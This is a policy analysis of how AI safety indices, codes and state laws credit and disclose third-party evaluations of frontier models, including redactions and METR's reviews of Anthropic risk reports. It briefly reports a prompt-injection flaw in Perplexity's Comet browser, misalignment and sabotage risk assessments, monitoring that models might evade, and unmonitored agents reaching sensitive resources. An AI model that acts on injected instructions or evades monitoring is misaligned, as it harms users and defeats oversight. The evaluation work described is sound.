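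SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, also helped to write G42's framework, which came third overall with 24% and received the study's best mark for external auditing. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's role and publish a quotation and a reason for every score, so readers can check whether they were too generous. The overlap is still awkward for a study that rewards independent scrutiny.

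Anthropic scored 75% on the criterion for external auditors because it promised a review about once a year. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer would check whether Anthropic had followed its own procedures, but not whether they had made its models safer. OpenAI's score on this criterion is 50% in the study's text but 75% in its results table.

Companies can also change their commitments. Stelling and colleagues report that Anthropic weakened a security standard one week before releasing Claude Opus 4, which the standard covered. Anthropic then published a new version of its whole policy in February 2026, after the assessment had closed, so its 34% score applies to the earlier version.

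### Why SaferAI stopped counting system cards

SaferAI's first ratings, from October 2024, drew on all public documents, including system cards and research papers, so a developer could get credit for an outside test it had described in a system card. According to *Towards quantitative AI risk management*, every company was still far from a strong score, which meant above 4 out of 5.

Stelling and colleagues dropped the other documents partly because large companies publish more of them, which could give those companies an unfair advantage. System cards also vary in detail, even between models from the same company. Both concerns are reasonable, and the narrower approach makes policies easier to compare.

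However, the wording of the scale makes the ratings sound broader than they are. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that 100% meant a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary fashion. That is consistent with SaferAI's own definition of 100%, which refers to exemplary implementation, but readers cannot tell from a policy alone whether a company has implemented its measures.

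### AI Lab Watch

AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, covered more of what companies do, but it is of limited use for comparing their third-party evaluations. Its summary of risk assessment calls on companies to test for dangerous capabilities but doesn't mention outside testers. Its safety research category gives companies credit for helping external researchers, including by giving them deep access to models, but that help doesn't have to involve evaluating a model before its release.

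Stein-Perlman launched the latest version of the scorecard in May 2025 and stopped maintaining it in September 2025, so it doesn't cover any of the models in the 2026 AI Safety Index. Stein-Perlman never meant readers to rely heavily on the scores, and *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* describes the scorecard as mostly "a collection of information". The scores still show how much the choice of evidence matters, since Google DeepMind got 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI's policy scores put Meta slightly ahead.

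### The AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 AI agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. These are products that can carry out tasks, such as filling in forms or editing software, with little supervision. The index uses public information to fill in 45 fields for each agent, including one for third-party testing, audits and red-teaming, but it doesn't score the agents.

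The entry in this field should give the scope of the outside testing and name the organisations involved, but it doesn't have to include findings. General compliance audits don't count, and tests of the underlying model alone usually don't either.

That last exclusion is important because most agents run on another company's model. A small firm that builds a shopping agent on one of OpenAI's models could cite the outside tests in OpenAI's system card, but those tests wouldn't show what the agent does once it can read a customer's email and spend their money.

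Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for only three of 30 agents: Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. They found no information about such testing for 23 others and did not explain the remaining four. HubSpot's agent may be one of those four, since HubSpot reported that a security company had tried to break into it but gave no methods or results.

The count of three is also hard to reconcile with the index's sample entry for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. That entry's third-party field cites a red-teaming test by Gray Swan, reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, yet Claude Code isn't one of the three. Staufer and colleagues may have left it out because Gray Swan tested the model rather than the agent. By their own rule, though, the field should then probably have been empty.

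They use "None found" when they found no public information and "None" when they confirmed there was nothing to find. Hazel, the imaginary developer that states that no outsider tested its model, would get "None", while a developer that said nothing about outside testing would get "None found". The other indices would do well to copy this distinction, because it shows readers the difference without anyone having to decide whether Hazel deserves a point for saying so.

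An agent marked "None found" may still have been tested. Staufer and colleagues emailed companies and gave them four weeks to correct their entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. A company that had commissioned a private test and ignored the email would look the same as one that had never commissioned any.

The field also leaves out tests that outsiders run without an invitation. Staufer and colleagues found no third-party testing for Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity that can act for its user, although security researchers had shown in 2025 that a malicious web page could give Comet instructions that it might carry out as if they came from the user. Under the index's definitions, such findings belong in a separate field for incidents and reported vulnerabilities. A reader who looked only at the third-party field would therefore think that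 no outsider had examined Comet's safety.

Some of that research came from Brave, which makes a rival browser. Brave doesn't depend on Perplexity for money or access, but it had a commercial reason to find fault. Readers can allow for that only if they know who did the research, so there is good reason to record evaluators' names even when an index gives no credit for them.

### EvalEval's split between developers and outsiders

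*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025), a project of the EvalEval coalition, maps the coverage and gaps of social-impact evaluations. It distinguishes first-party evaluations, which developers run on their own models, from third-party ones.

The coalition's website applies the same distinction to the results for individual models. A guide from EvalEval gives the example of a flagship model for which 31% of the results came from the developer and 69% from others. In some categories, the results came only from the developer or only from others. The guide advises policymakers to look for corroboration before relying on the numbers in a category that has no independent results.

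This approach could help Rowan, the imaginary developer that lost its FMTI point because it never mentioned Corvid's report. If the unit is a result, Corvid's findings would count as third-party evidence about Rowan's model whether or not Rowan had linked to them.

However, the percentage is a poor measure of a developer's openness. If a model has 31 results from its developer and 69 from outsiders, the third-party share is 69%. Had the developer kept 20 of its own results private, the share would have been 86% with no extra work by outsiders. The percentage also doesn't show how demanding the tests were, since a score on a standard quiz and a finding from a two-week investigation may each count as one result. It is most useful for finding categories with no outside results.

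### STREAM's grades for reporting

STREAM is a standard for describing tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, designed it for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Several co-authors work at METR and SecureBio, so evaluators helped write this standard too.

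The unit of scoring is a single test in a single model report, their term for a system card or similar document. There are 28 criteria, covering the purpose of the test, how the testers built and graded it, how they got the model to do its best, how it performed, how people performed, and what the developer concluded. A report gets 1 point for satisfying a criterion, 0.5 for partly satisfying it and 0 otherwise. Three of the criteria show how the half points work:

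| Subject | Half a point | Full point |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The report describes the ability that the test measures and the threat it relates to, including who might do harm and how | It also explains why the test is a suitable measure, and any major limitation |
| Meaning of the score | The report states whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability | It also gives the score ranges that would show this, the reasons for them, and whether the developer set them before the test |
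| Example | The report includes one question and a sample answer | It also states whether the example is typical of the test |

Details like these can change what a result means. To test its o3 model, OpenAI took a published set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures and made them open-ended. That made the test harder and more realistic, but a reader who didn't know about the change might compare o3's score with scores on the easier version.

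None of the 28 criteria covers whether a third party ran the test. A developer that describes its own test thoroughly will score higher than one that hires an excellent evaluator and reports the work in two sentences. McCaslin and colleagues see third parties mainly as readers who check the report, though third parties can also vouch for sensitive details that a developer leaves out.

Suppose Corvid gives Cedar's model a 40-question biology test. Cedar's system card states that the model answered 31 questions correctly and links to Corvid's full report. That would earn Cedar the capabilities point in the 2023 FMTI. STREAM counts only what is in the document being graded, so Cedar would get credit for the number of questions and perhaps for the score, but not for an example question or a comparison with human experts, even if Corvid's report has both.

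McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in one place, which is a sensible aim for a busy official comparing several models. But under their rule, Cedar scores higher for retelling Corvid's findings than for sending readers to Corvid's own account, even though the evaluator's account is usually more trustworthy. A scorer could avoid this by grading Corvid's report separately, since McCaslin and colleagues intend the standard for evaluators as well as companies.

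*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the STREAM standard with three reports that developers published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. According to the paper, several developers already share many details of their tests with particular outside bodies, such as government AI safety institutes. Publishing more of those details would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements to the tests.

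A high STREAM score doesn't mean the model is safe or the test is good. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a developer could report a badly flawed test perfectly, but then readers would at least have the information to spot the flaws. A more serious weakness is that STREAM grades only the tests a report includes. If Cedar commissioned two tests from Corvid and left the worse result out of its card, the grade for the other test wouldn't change.

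### What each framework would reward

To earn more credit for third-party evaluation, a developer would have to do different work for each framework. For SaferAI, it could add a firm sentence about outside auditors to its safety policy without commissioning a test. STREAM would require several pages on how a test worked, but would give the same credit if the developer had run the test itself. A reader who wants to know whether outsiders found a model dangerous should therefore look for a detailed report first, then check who wrote it and who paid for it.

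| Framework | A promise to use outsiders | The evaluator's name | An outsider's published result | A report detailed enough to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's policy scores | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI Agent Index | No | Recorded, without a score | Not required | Not required |
| EvalEval's split of results | No | No | Counted, without a score | Counted like any other result |
| STREAM | No | No | A little credit | Yes, whoever ran the test |

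## What happens to the score when results are partial, redacted or withheld?

A developer reliably loses a point for withholding an outside evaluator's findings only under the 2023 and 2024 editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI). Even under those editions, scorers can excuse a gap in a risk evaluation if someone explains it. The 2025 edition doesn't require developers to disclose findings, and in the AI Safety Index each expert decides how much a redaction matters.

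### Why findings stay private

Publishing some details of an evaluation, such as a model's best answers in a biology test or its output in a hacking test, would help people do harm. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for them. Publishing that output at once would help criminals attack the software. An evaluator could safely publish most of the details after software makers fix the vulnerabilities, but a recipe for a more dangerous biological virus stays dangerous.

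Governments also withhold information about evaluations. Anthropic never receives the details of the US nuclear agency's tests, so it can't publish them.

Developers also often cite commercial interest. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Bommasani and colleagues reported in 2023 that companies often made both arguments, but replied that neither removes the risks those companies acknowledge or the value of being open about them.

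The commercial argument is sometimes true, but it deserves suspicion. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and evidently stayed in business, but Wan and colleagues found in 2025 that it had stopped disclosing them. IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the FMTI in 2025, so a company can disclose nearly everything the index asks for and stay in business, though IBM has fewer secrets that the leading laboratories would want.

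A non-disclosure agreement is a weaker reason for withholding results than it looks, because it shows that somebody wanted secrecy but not who or why. The evaluator may want to protect test questions it plans to reuse, or the developer may want to keep bad results from getting out.

Developers don't give embarrassment as a reason for withholding results, and outsiders can rarely prove that it was the reason, because the same material can be both embarrassing and sensitive. For example, a list of misbehavior that a company's monitoring missed would make the company look careless, but it would also help anyone trying to evade the monitoring.

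### Partial results under a one-point rule

The FMTI's scoring is binary, although some secondary accounts mention half points. A scorer therefore has to give a partial disclosure either the full point or none.

The amount of disclosure required for a point affects what a developer has reason to publish. Suppose Corvid's report on Birch's model contains ten findings. If the rule requires only some findings, Birch can earn the point by publishing two reassuring ones, and publishing the other eight wouldn't raise its score. If the rule requires all ten, publishing nine scores zero, the same as publishing none. A graded rule could seem fairer, giving Birch 0.2 for two findings and 0.9 for nine. But because such a rule counts findings without weighing their importance, Birch would still get 0.9 if the finding it withheld was that the model helped with a nerve agent.

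The 2023 FMTI (Bommasani et al.) includes an exception for partly undisclosed evaluations in its indicator on third-party evaluation of risks. Scorers "may accept a justification" for the missing part, which can come from the developer or from the outside evaluator. The 2024 edition kept the indicator.

The word "may" leaves the decision to the scorers. The exception covers only part of an evaluation, so a developer that publishes no findings can't use it, however good its reasons. Letting the evaluator supply the justification is sensible, since Corvid has less to gain than Birch from hiding a bad result. But the notes don't define a good justification or limit how much can be missing. In a twelve-page report, the missing part could be one page of prompts or ten pages of results.

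Birch blacked out only the page that describes Corvid's dangerous tasks, so readers can still see that its model gave usable help with 3 of the 20. If Birch explains that the tasks are hazardous, it should get the risks point. Without an explanation, the scorers would have to decide whether the published findings are enough on their own.

The notes on capabilities contain no such exception, but a test of hacking or biological skill measures both a capability and a risk. With the same redacted report, Birch could therefore earn the risks point if it gives a justification, but it might not earn the capabilities point.

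### The contract rule of 2025

In the 2025 FMTI, Wan and colleagues generally award the point when a contract forbids disclosure and the developer clearly says so. The rule suits indicators such as the one on compensation for licensed data. If a newspaper sells its archive to a developer on condition that the price stays secret, the developer can still disclose that it paid.

The notes on pre-deployment risk evaluation are narrower than the general rule, allowing a developer to omit terms but not names. If a non-disclosure agreement hid Corvid's name, the developer would seem to fail under these notes, even though the general rule might excuse the omission. The specific notes should prevail, since a reader can do little with an anonymous evaluator. The indicator on contracted parties requires only numbers, which few contracts would prevent a developer from disclosing.

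Neither indicator requires a developer to disclose findings or to justify withholding them. Disclosing a clause that forbids Corvid to publish can even help Birch earn the pre-deployment point, because the clause is one of the terms Birch has to disclose.

That is a defensible way to score openness about terms, but the contract rule is flawed as a general exception because developers help write the contracts. A developer that wants to keep something private can ask for a confidentiality clause and then cite it. The FMTI team could fix this by accepting a contract as an excuse only when the other party asked for secrecy and refused to waive it. Scorers would need some evidence of the refusal, but one sentence from the evaluator would be enough.

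### Expert discretion and outside attestation

The AI Safety Index has no fixed deduction for a redaction, so an expert can weigh the reason for it against what is missing. Most experts would forgive Birch for redacting dangerous tasks but would be much harsher if it had redacted the result of 3 in 20. Experts can account for that difference better than any binary rule can. But the Future of Life Institute publishes only averaged domain grades, so neither Birch nor its customers would learn whether the redaction had lowered its grade.

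STREAM limits how many points a developer loses for withholding hazardous information by spreading them over 28 criteria, most of which a developer can satisfy without revealing anything dangerous. A developer that considers every test question too hazardous to publish would lose at most one point for leaving out an example, and could still earn the points for explaining the test's purpose and what the score means.

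STREAM also allows *attestation*, in which an outsider reads the secret material and tells the public something about it. None of the other frameworks has a rule for crediting attestation, though an expert on the AI Safety Index's panel could choose to credit it.

| Framework | Findings partly redacted, with a reason | All findings withheld under a contract |
|---|---|---|
| FMTI, 2023 and 2024 | Scorers may still award the risks point | No point for risks or capabilities |
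| FMTI, 2025 | No effect | No effect if the developer names the evaluators and discloses the other terms |
| AI Safety Index | Each expert decides | Each expert decides |
| SaferAI's policy scores | No effect | No effect |
| AI Agent Index | Test still recorded | Test still recorded |
| EvalEval's split of results | Only the published results count | Nothing to count |
| STREAM | Lower marks on the affected criteria | No marks for results, but some for describing the test |

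### METR's October 2026 review

A recent case shows how hard these rules are to apply. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic gave METR a fuller, unpublished version, and METR published a review of the misalignment section on 20 October.

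In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, as a best guess. But they thought it was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

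Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and kept all of its conclusions. The public can therefore read the whole review, which is critical.

The public version of the Risk Report describes how Anthropic monitors the use of its models inside the company, and includes a section on the limitations of that monitoring. The private version contained further examples, which led METR to judge the monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR disclosed this judgment in its review, but readers can't examine the examples behind it.

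Anthropic may have had a sound reason to withhold the examples, since they could help someone evade its monitoring. But withholding them made its safeguards look better. A reader who had only the public report would have been too optimistic about the safeguards, and wouldn't have known it until METR's review came out two months later.

Anthropic would probably get the risks point under the 2023 FMTI rule. METR is independent enough to qualify, its findings are public, and Anthropic's October announcement links to METR's page of risk assessments. However, Anthropic posted the announcement five days before the review appeared, so a strict scorer might want a link to the review itself. The scorer would also have to decide whether the review describes the flagship model, since the misalignment section concentrates on Mythos 5 and a model that Anthropic calls only Model 2. The withheld examples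 wouldn't affect the score, because they are missing from the developer's report and the rule concerns the third party's results.

The justification clause wouldn't apply either, because it covers undisclosed parts of an outside evaluation. In this case, an outside party published everything it wrote about evidence that the developer had withheld.

The review would carry little weight under the 2025 rules. It came months after the date that Anthropic's report covers, so it is unlikely to count as evaluation before release. METR disclosed Anthropic's veto, a kind of control that the pre-deployment indicator covers, but Anthropic would earn the point only if it disclosed the veto itself. For the other indicator, METR would add one to Anthropic's count of non-profits if the two had a contract.

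The AI Safety Index stopped collecting evidence in June, so its July 2026 grades couldn't reflect METR's review of Anthropic's report. In a later edition, the review would be relevant to the indicator on independent review, on which every company has so far been marked "Not Mentioned". An expert would find named reviewers, a clear scope and an unredacted publication, but also that METR worked only from Anthropic's report, without the data behind it, and that the reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight". A fair expert would give some credit and want a deeper review next time.

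SaferAI's policy scores wouldn't change, and STREAM doesn't apply to misalignment.

### More access, more redactions

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team much deeper access, similar to an employee's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but this time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

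However, METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the loss more serious, because an outside expert who saw the evidence might reasonably have reached a different conclusion.

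On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Some of the private material would have been useful to the public and of little use to a competitor. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the consultancy founder Brinsa (2026), compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading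 indicators. The public wording was consistent with that figure, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was about it.

Under the 2023 rule, the November assessment could earn the same point as the October review, which was much more limited but is public in full. The November assessment could qualify because METR's conclusions are public and Anthropic has given a justification for the missing part, although that part includes most of the best evidence.

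Deducting points for redactions would also be a problem, because it would rank the limited review higher and Anthropic could improve its score by showing METR less. An evaluator that sees only what the developer is willing to publish will never need a redaction, but it will also miss the examples that changed METR's mind in October.

### Do exceptions reward secrecy?

Critics of these exceptions can cite the parts of Anthropic's case that made the company look better than the private evidence did. If a company can earn full credit by citing competition in general terms, the score gives it no reason to publish more.

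In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators' evidence should be published so that outside scientists can read it and form their own views. Otherwise, they can't tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one. She also wants companies to learn from one another, which she says they do mainly through what they publish, since competitors find it hard to share details in private.

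This last argument conflicts directly with Anthropic's reason for redacting. Cotra wants rivals to learn how a company trains and monitors its models, while Anthropic wants to avoid speeding rivals up. Both aims are reasonable, and they often concern different information. A method for catching a misbehaving model would help another company be safer, but a method for training a stronger model would mostly help it go faster, which Anthropic has both safety and commercial reasons to avoid. An index could therefore accept competition as a reason for withholding training methods but not safeguard failures. Some material will fall into both groups, and Cotra accepts that evaluators have to allow for some redactions.

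The reply to the critics is that a rigid rule would penalise developers for being careful. A company that asks government specialists to test for nuclear risks must accept secrecy to get their help. If it then scores zero while a company that commissions an easy public test scores a point, the index encourages developers to choose the wrong test. The same problem arises with hazardous details, which an index should not reward developers for publishing.

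The reply makes a convincing case for withholding details but a much weaker one for withholding conclusions. An evaluator can almost always publish a sentence on whether it found a serious problem without revealing how to cause one. That sentence is enough for level 4 on the disclosure scale used earlier, even if most of the report's evidence is missing. The indices should always require the evaluator's main conclusion and be flexible about the supporting details.

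The terms of METR's November assessment are a good model for scoring redactions. An index could excuse a redaction if the developer explains what kind of material is missing and why, and if an evaluator that has read the material is allowed to tell the public whether the conclusions depend on it. Scorers could check both conditions in published documents. This is also fairer than asking scorers, who haven't seen the material, to judge the developer's excuse.

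The value of an attestation depends on which question the evaluator answers, and this varies across METR's reviews of earlier Anthropic reports. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts but couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist of questions. When reviewing a later sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read five passages missing from the public version and discussed the redactions in its review. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covered the February report, found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. That report relied partly on private evidence, but METR didn't examine whether Anthropic was right to keep it private. A rule that gave credit whenever an outsider had seen the withheld material would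 score all three cases the same.

The evaluator's right to speak also has to exist before anyone knows the findings. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing the critical October review to be published unchanged. But if it had used its veto, the public would probably never have known the review existed, and a scorer could not have distinguished Anthropic from a company that never asked for one. Developers will be most tempted to use a veto when the findings are worst. An index should therefore give more credit to a developer that has no veto than to one that has a veto but hasn't yet used it.

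Silent omissions are harder to score than redactions, because a redaction shows readers that something is missing. The August Risk Report includes some candid disclosures, such as an episode in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic for such disclosures on the presumption that it hasn't left out something worse. Readers of the public version can't test that presumption. An evaluator with the private version can compare the two, and an index's compilers could ask the evaluator to report any important difference that the developer hasn't marked.

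## What do laws and codes require developers to publish about third-party evaluations?

New state laws in California, New York and Illinois require AI developers to tell the public how far outsiders took part in assessing a model's risks, but don't clearly require them to publish what the outsiders found. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, companies give those findings to a regulator, but the code doesn't clearly require them to publish the findings either. Illinois also requires a yearly audit, in which the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own safety policy but doesn't have to test a model.

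### When the EU code requires outside testing

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary, so its detailed duties apply only to developers that sign it. Hill (2025) reported in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Commission's AI Office would be able to enforce the Act's rules from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for existing ones.

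The code's safety chapter deals with *systemic risks*, large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. Signatories must always consider four: loss of human control, large cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Before release, they test the model for each risk themselves, and under Appendix 3.5 they must also have independent external evaluators test it, with two exceptions.

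One exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one on the risk in question. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause that harm. The new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the developer must not know of anything else that would materially raise the risk. This suits a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. Because the exception applies to each risk separately, a model might need outside tests for hacking but not for biology.

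The other exception covers a developer that looks for a qualified evaluator and can't appoint one. The developer has to start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Developers could often need this exception, because evaluators are few and sometimes too busy, as METR was for GPT-5.5. But a developer could also fail to appoint anyone because it offered poor terms, and the code has no explicit test for that. The AI Office would have to identify such cases from the justification the developer must supply.

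An evaluator counts as independent only if it has no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and reaches its conclusions free of the developer's control. Because the rule bars dependence rather than payment, an evaluator could probably charge a modest fee and still qualify. Scale AI, which Meta partly owns, would have difficulty qualifying as an independent evaluator of Meta's models.

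### The access that evaluators get

Signatories must give outside evaluators the same kinds of resources as their own testing teams. Appendix 3.4 lists these resources. Where appropriate, evaluators get the model's written reasoning, its internal activations and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also get relevant information about training data and earlier test results, and enough computing power to repeat their tests.

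Evaluators must also have enough time, and the code gives at least 20 business days, or four working weeks, as an example that suits most risks and methods. The longest access that OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported to the Future of Life Institute in 2026 was two to three weeks. This suggests that current practice is on the low side, but it doesn't prove that either company fell short, because the 20 days include designing the tests and analysing the results, and evaluators can do some of that without the model.

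The code also bars signatories from storing or analysing records of evaluators' tests without the evaluators' express permission. This is stricter than OpenAI's practice of deleting such records only on request.

### What the regulator sees and what the public sees

Before releasing a model, a signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office. The parts that concern outside evaluators are much more demanding than any index's criteria:

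- any available reports by the evaluators
- the reasons for choosing them, or for having none
- the access and resources they received
- whether and how their input affected the decision to release the model

The report must also contain all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The developer can't redact any of this unless national security law requires it.

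The developer has to hand over evaluators' reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. It could therefore agree to a secrecy clause with Corvid, the imaginary laboratory, and then cite that clause to withhold Corvid's report, much as it could under the 2025 FMTI. This gap is smaller than the one in the FMTI because the developer would still have to give the AI Office the relevant results, though it might give them only in its own words.

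If the AI Office believes a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can release its model and send the full Model Report up to 15 business days later. In the meantime, the developer sends an interim version, which must explain the decision to release but doesn't have to include the evaluators' reports.

Signatories have to tell the public far less. They must publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary must include a high-level description of the risk assessment results, but it doesn't have to mention outside evaluators. A signatory could have Corvid test its model for a month, send Corvid's full report to regulators in Brussels and tell the public nothing about it, which is level 0 on the disclosure scale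 used earlier.

After releasing a model, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable public version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. They must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Evaluators can therefore publish a full report, but no one is required to produce one.

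Sending findings to the AI Office lets it read hazardous details that nobody should publish and compare different developers' evidence. However, customers and outside researchers cannot tell whether the evaluators raised serious concerns or whether the office acted on them. The code would be better if signatories also had to publish each evaluator's main conclusion.

### California and New York

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, reproduces the act that California adopted that month. The act places its main duties on *large frontier developers*, meaning those that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

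When such a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report, which can be part of the system card. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same words. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

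The third-party clause therefore requires developers to disclose outsiders' involvement but not their findings. Alder, the imaginary developer whose card has one sentence about Corvid's two-week test, would comply, and could probably leave out Corvid's name. That puts the duty at level 1 on the scale, although a strict regulator might argue that a company can't convey the "extent" of outsiders' involvement without describing what they tested.

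The clause on results could still make some outside findings public. If a company's safety policy makes Corvid's test part of the company's own risk assessment, the company has to summarise the results of that assessment, presumably including Corvid's. But it could merge Corvid's results with its own without attributing them. Readers would then know that outsiders took part and that the company judged the overall risk to be low, but not whether the outsiders agreed.

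It is also unclear what a company must publish if it used no outside evaluators. The wording of the acts suggests that it should disclose this, since the extent of evaluators' involvement can be zero. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) paraphrases the duty as covering the involvement of third-party evaluators "if any", and on that reading a company might be allowed to leave the subject out.

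Both acts also require each large developer to publish a safety policy that covers its use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the developer's safeguards. The requirements differ slightly, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* treats them as identical. California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" this, while New York requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" it. Neither provision requires the developer to use third parties.

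Unlike a points-based index, the acts ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Elm, the imaginary developer that hired four laboratories and published only the two favorable reports, would risk breaking the law if it implied that every outside test had gone well. It would have a defense if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

Companies can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These requirements are stricter than the FMTI's 2023 rule, under which scorers "may" accept a justification. But no outsider has to confirm that the redactions leave the conclusions unchanged.

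Both states considered going further by requiring outside audits, but neither kept the requirement in its final law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended SB 53 to require annual audits from 2030, a date it chose to give the new auditing industry time to grow. New York's bill originally had a similar requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without outside verification, California may be able to enforce its law only in fairly egregious cases. That seems right, because state officials have little means of checking a transparency report.

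### The Illinois audit

Illinois did adopt an audit requirement when its governor signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The law copies California's wording on the extent of third-party involvement and adds the audit. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

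From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, each large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's section on safety policies and transparency reports. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, which would rule out Scale AI as Meta's auditor. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment terms can't depend on the audit's result.

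The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of the documents the company has published. To protect its secrets, the company can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the materials on company premises. The auditor then writes a report on whether the company has substantially complied, where it has deviated and how good its internal controls are. The report must list the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest.

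Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If those officials ask to see the report, the company can still apply the redactions the act permits. European regulators get much fuller access to a developer's evidence.

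The act refers to an audit of compliance, although the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* describes it as a safety audit of the models themselves. Suppose a developer's safety policy commits it to having an outside laboratory test every model for help with weapons. If the developer skips the test, the auditor should report a deviation. If the laboratory runs the test and finds that the model gives dangerous help, the developer could still pass the audit, provided it then did whatever its policy requires. A weak policy is easier to follow than a demanding one, so a less careful company could pass its audit while a more careful one fails.

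The audit is still useful because, until now, outsiders have rarely been able to check whether a company kept its published promise to use outside evaluators. The auditor can also check redactions, because the same section of the act covers them. The penalties are modest, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the act covers, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so companies may care more about the embarrassment of a published deviation than about the fine.

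### Index points for obeying the law

The table shows the least that the public can expect under each duty.

| Duty | What the public gets | Level on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, testing before release | Possibly a general summary of the risk assessment | 0 |
| EU code, access after release | Whatever the evaluators decide to publish | 0, but up to 6 if they publish |
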